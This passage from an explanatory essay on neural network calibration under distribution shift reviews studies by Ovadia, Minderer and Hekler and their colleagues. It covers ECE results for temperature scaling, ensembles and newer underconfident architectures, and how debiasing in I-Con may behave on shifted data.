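In all four sets, every image still belongs to one of the network's classes. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) also tests networks on inputs that belong to none of their classes, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Every prediction is then wrong, so the ECE equals the mean confidence. With ten classes it is at least 0.1, because the largest of ten probabilities cannot be smaller.

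### Why calibration does not carry over

A network is calibrated at a confidence of 0.8 if it is right on 80% of the images that receive this confidence, so its calibration depends on which images the test set contains. Suppose two thirds of the images that receive 0.8 are sharp and one third are blurred, and the network is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 50% of the blurred ones. Its average accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated. If a dirty lens reverses the proportions, the average falls to 65% and the network is overconfident by 0.15, although its confidence is still 0.8 and its accuracy on each kind of image has not changed.

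A change in the proportions of sharp and blurred images would not harm calibration if the network's confidence were right for each kind separately. But a network can be calibrated overall because its errors on different kinds of images cancel, which Mimori and colleagues call grouping loss.

The example is also mild, because the original data already contained blurred images. Heavy corruption produces images unlike any in the training set, and neither the training loss nor a temperature fitted on ordinary images directly constrains the network's confidence on them.

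### Corrupted images and averaged networks

To measure how quickly calibration deteriorates, Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 damaged copies of its test set (16 types of damage at five intensities). They compared the ordinary network with several methods for improving its probabilities, including temperature scaling, dropout and an ensemble. They fitted the temperature on undamaged images. Dropout here switches off random units at prediction time as well as in training and averages the outputs of many runs. The ensemble averages the outputs of ten networks trained from different random starting weights.

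The table gives the ECE in percent. A quarter of the damaged test sets had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

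Temperature scaling still helped on damaged images, but much less than the ensemble did when the damage was severe. The fitted temperature is one fixed number, so it cannot increase as the images get worse.

An ensemble can adjust its confidence to each image because its networks tend to agree on familiar images and may disagree on strange ones. If there are two classes, and half of the networks choose "cat" with a confidence of 0.95 while the other half choose "dog" with the same confidence, the average confidence in each class is 0.5. Calibrated deep clustering relies on the same effect when it averages predictions over similar images. Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble did better merely because it had more weights. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

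The results were less favourable for predicting clicks on 37 million records of online advertisements. The researchers created shift by replacing categories in the records with random new ones. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%, and the ensemble, at 10.0%, did no better than the ordinary network.

Performance on ordinary test data poorly predicted performance under shift. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the weights had the lowest accuracy on the normal test set but the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced digits. In a genetics task, a classifier for ten classes of bacteria received sequences from 60 unknown classes mixed in with the known ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions with confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

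### Differences between architectures

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared architectures instead of calibration methods in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They measured 180 networks from 16 families on ImageNet and 78 shifted versions of it. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Their ECE also rose more slowly than that of the other families as the damage to the images became more severe.

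Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images. In one pair of vision transformers, the larger network had a lower error rate than the smaller one (11.8% against 19.4%) but a higher ECE (1.7% against 1.0%). Under strong shift, larger networks were usually better calibrated.

The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. For one ResNet-based network, the ECE on ImageNet after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% with 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pretraining images. Minderer and colleagues conclude, largely by elimination, that architecture probably matters a great deal, but the model families also differ in how they were trained.

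They also found that the families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet still had the best combination on the other test sets. This seems to contradict the earlier study, but Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for obtaining probabilities on a fixed architecture, not different families. Debiased training also changes the method but not the architecture, so their less encouraging result is more relevant to *I-Con*.

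### Newer networks start out underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, repeated the comparison with newer networks and found a different pattern. They tested three established architectures (ResNet, the vision transformer ViT and Swin Transformer) and three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, while BEiT and EVA are transformers that first learn to fill in hidden parts of images. The 97 shifted test sets were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and 95 versions of ImageNet-C, which cover 19 types of image damage at five severities each.

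On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for ViT. Reliability diagrams show that the newer networks tend to be underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was 76.8%.

Under shift, the two groups moved in opposite directions.

| | Established networks | Newer networks |
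|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, with rising severity | ECE rises | ECE falls |
| ImageNet-V2, compared with ImageNet | ECE rises by 1.6 to 5.1 points | ECE falls by 2.2 to 3.7 points |
| ImageNet-A, compared with ImageNet | ECE rises sharply | ECE stays roughly the same |

The newer networks also made more mistakes as the damage increased, so their falling ECE needs an explanation.

### Two errors that cancel

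Hekler and colleagues explain the effect of shift on calibration by the direction of the initial error. Shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offsets the existing error in a network that starts out underconfident. For example, if an underconfident network gives every image in a test set the same confidence, its ECE is the distance between confidence and accuracy, and ECE falls as shift narrows that distance.

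| | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Moderate shift | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Severe shift | 0.65 | 0.50 | +0.15 |

Under moderate shift the ECE falls from 0.10 to 0 because accuracy drops by 13 points and confidence by only 3, which closes the gap between them. The network's confidence has not become a better guide to whether its predictions are correct. A network that responded correctly to the shift would have lowered its confidence by the full 13 points, to 0.62, and its ECE on the shifted images would have stayed at 0.10.

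This matters to anyone who monitors a network's confidence to detect problems. Ovadia and colleagues list such monitoring as one purpose of calibrated probabilities, since labels are often unavailable once a network is in use. In the example, someone who saw only the mean confidence would notice less than a quarter of the fall in accuracy.

A low ECE on a shifted test set is thus hard to interpret without knowing the calibration error on familiar data and whether it reflects overconfidence or underconfidence. It is also a poor guide to calibration under other shifts. The network in the table, for example, has an ECE of 0 at one severity and 0.15 at the next.

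Minderer and colleagues had already found the same pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the one family in their main comparison that was strongly underconfident on ImageNet. Its ECE fell as the images became more damaged. They describe such networks as biased towards a high level of shift, not as better calibrated in general. To remove this bias, they fitted a temperature for each network on ordinary ImageNet images before comparing them on damaged ones. The ECE of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent then rose with damage, like that of every other family.

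### Temperature scaling removes the offset

Fitting a temperature to the underconfident network in the example would raise its confidence on familiar images from 0.75 to 0.85 and reduce its ECE on them to 0. If confidence still fell by 0.03 under moderate shift, it would be 0.82 on the shifted images, where accuracy is 0.72. The network would then be overconfident on those images, and its ECE on them would rise from 0 to 0.10.

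Hekler and colleagues measured this effect. On ordinary ImageNet images, temperature scaling cut the ECE of ConvNeXt from 9.4% to 1.6% and that of ViT from 3.8% to 2.1%. But it raised the ECE of EVA by 1.8 percentage points at the fourth level of image damage and by 3.4 points at the fifth. It also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is moderate. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT, which were not underconfident before scaling, became better calibrated on both test sets, though they improved less on ImageNet-A.

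More flexible recalibration methods had the same problem. Isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves gave the lowest errors on ordinary images, but their advantage shrank as the damage increased. On ViT at the highest severity, temperature scaling was better than both. A flexible function can fit finer details of the relation between confidence and accuracy, and these details may not hold for damaged images.

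Cancellation explains only part of the newer networks' improvement. Their confidence rose less relative to their accuracy than the established networks' confidence did. After recalibration on ordinary images, which removes most of the initial offset, they still had a lower ECE under severe shift than the established networks. This is much better evidence of robustness than the falling ECE of the raw outputs.

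Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt where reliable calibration is important, and suggest correcting its underconfidence on ordinary data with temperature scaling. But their results on ImageNet-A show that whether rescaling helps depends on how far the data differ from ImageNet, and a user has to decide whether to rescale before seeing future data.

### Possible causes of the underconfidence

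The 2025 comparison does not establish why the newer networks are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data, and training techniques such as data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes. They did not test these separately, which they write would take a large study with many training runs. Their comparison has only one network per architecture on ImageNet, and those networks differ in several of these factors at once.

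Regularisation is a plausible cause. One technique they cite, CutMix, pastes part of one image into another and divides the label between the two classes, which softens the training targets as label smoothing does. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in the 2021 study trained with label smoothing, and Minderer and colleagues suggest that this may explain its underconfidence.

Experiments on medical images give some further evidence that training matters. Hekler and colleagues took ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT networks pretrained on ImageNet and retrained them on four datasets.

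| Dataset | Images | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types of lesion |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four diagnoses |

The networks were trained on labelled images from each dataset, so these experiments mainly test whether the findings from ImageNet hold in another field, and some did not. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. Temperature scaling was among the most reliable recalibration methods, whereas the more flexible methods had done better on ImageNet.

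The researchers then damaged the skin photographs at five severities in 15 ways, including black corners and written characters like those in real clinical images. On these images, the ECE rose with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues infer that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet comes from training, especially from extensive pretraining on similar images, and not from the architecture. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since the images and the number of classes also changed. The result would also follow if retraining had removed the initial underconfidence, because the shift would then have no offset to cancel. The paper shows no reliability diagrams for the medical networks that would settle this.

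### Lowering confidence for every image

Label smoothing gives the clearest evidence of what general softening does under shift, because researchers can vary the smoothing weight alone. Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 networks on ImageNet with different smoothing weights and tested them on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, the best-calibrated networks were always ones trained with smoothing, but the best smoothing weight depended on the severity of the corruption. After they fitted a temperature for each network on uncorrupted images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

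They conclude that smoothing lowers confidence much as temperature scaling does, but without fitting the amount to any data. For calibration, they advise training without smoothing and rescaling afterwards. Wang and Zhang found similar results on ordinary test images, so smoothing's disadvantage after recalibration is not limited to shifted data.

The effect of target-side mixing in *I-Con* should depend on the amount of shift in the same way, because its ideal confidence is also independent of accuracy. The table shows confidence minus accuracy for the earlier clustering network, which has ten equal clusters and 90% accuracy, assuming that its confidence stays at the ideal value on every test set. Real confidences would fall somewhat under shift.

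| Debiasing weight α | Ideal confidence | Familiar images, 90% right | Moderate shift, 80% right | Severe shift, 67% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.905 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.797 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.669 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.00 |

Each positive weight appears well calibrated on exactly one of the three test sets. Testing only on familiar images would favor a weight of 0.2, while testing only on severely shifted images would favor 0.6. In every row, confidence minus accuracy grows by 0.23 from the first test set to the last, so none of the networks responds better to the shift than the others.

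A constant offset can still be useful to someone who expects severe shift and has no labelled examples of it, because they may prefer a network that is underconfident on familiar images. But they would have to guess how much to lower confidence for future data, and they could apply that guess equally well without retraining by setting the temperature above its fitted value. Two-sided mixing is harder to use this way because any offset depends on when training stops.

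### Transfer tests of debiased features

*I-Con*'s experiments on other datasets concern contrastive learning, not clustering. Alshammari and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs and used its features to classify images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one of two evaluations, they classified each image by its three nearest labelled neighbours in feature space. They ran this evaluation with both the Gaussian and the Student's t forms of the learned distribution.

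| Nearest-neighbour accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, Gaussian | CIFAR-100, Gaussian | CIFAR-10, Student's t | CIFAR-100, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 80.02 | 40.27 | 88.14 | 30.75 |
| α = 0.2 | 84.07 | 43.19 | 88.34 | 32.88 |
| α = 0.4 | 85.06 | 43.29 | 88.50 | 34.26 |
| α = 0.6 | 85.90 | 29.79 | 88.92 | 32.51 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with every increase in the debiasing weight, but on CIFAR-100 it rose only up to a weight of 0.4 and then fell. With the Gaussian form, it fell from 43.29% to 29.79%, more than ten points below the result without mixing. Choosing the weight by accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have led to 0.6, the worst value for CIFAR-100.

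That drop may be unusually large. In the other evaluation, which trains a linear classifier on the features, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 32.53% to 30.67%. With the Student's t-distribution, nearest-neighbour accuracy fell by less than two points. Alshammari and colleagues report no repeated runs for these experiments, so the steep fall could come from one unlucky run.

Features trained on STL-10 transferred more evenly to Oxford-IIIT Pet, a collection of pet photographs used for a two-class task. With the Student's t-distribution, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 81.41% without mixing, 84.13% at a weight of 0.4 and 83.04% at 0.6. A classifier trained on the features reached 83.40% without mixing and 84.51% at 0.6. This is probably a milder test, because STL-10 also contains cats and dogs.

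All these figures are accuracies, and *I-Con* reports no confidences for the transfer tests. Those tests use labelled images from the new dataset to classify its other images, so they measure how useful the features are on that dataset rather than how a fixed classifier behaves when its inputs change. A test of calibration under shift would keep the ImageNet clustering networks fixed, match their clusters to classes on ordinary validation images, and run them on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. Fitting one temperature per network on the ordinary images would then distinguish lower starting confidence from a better response to corruption.
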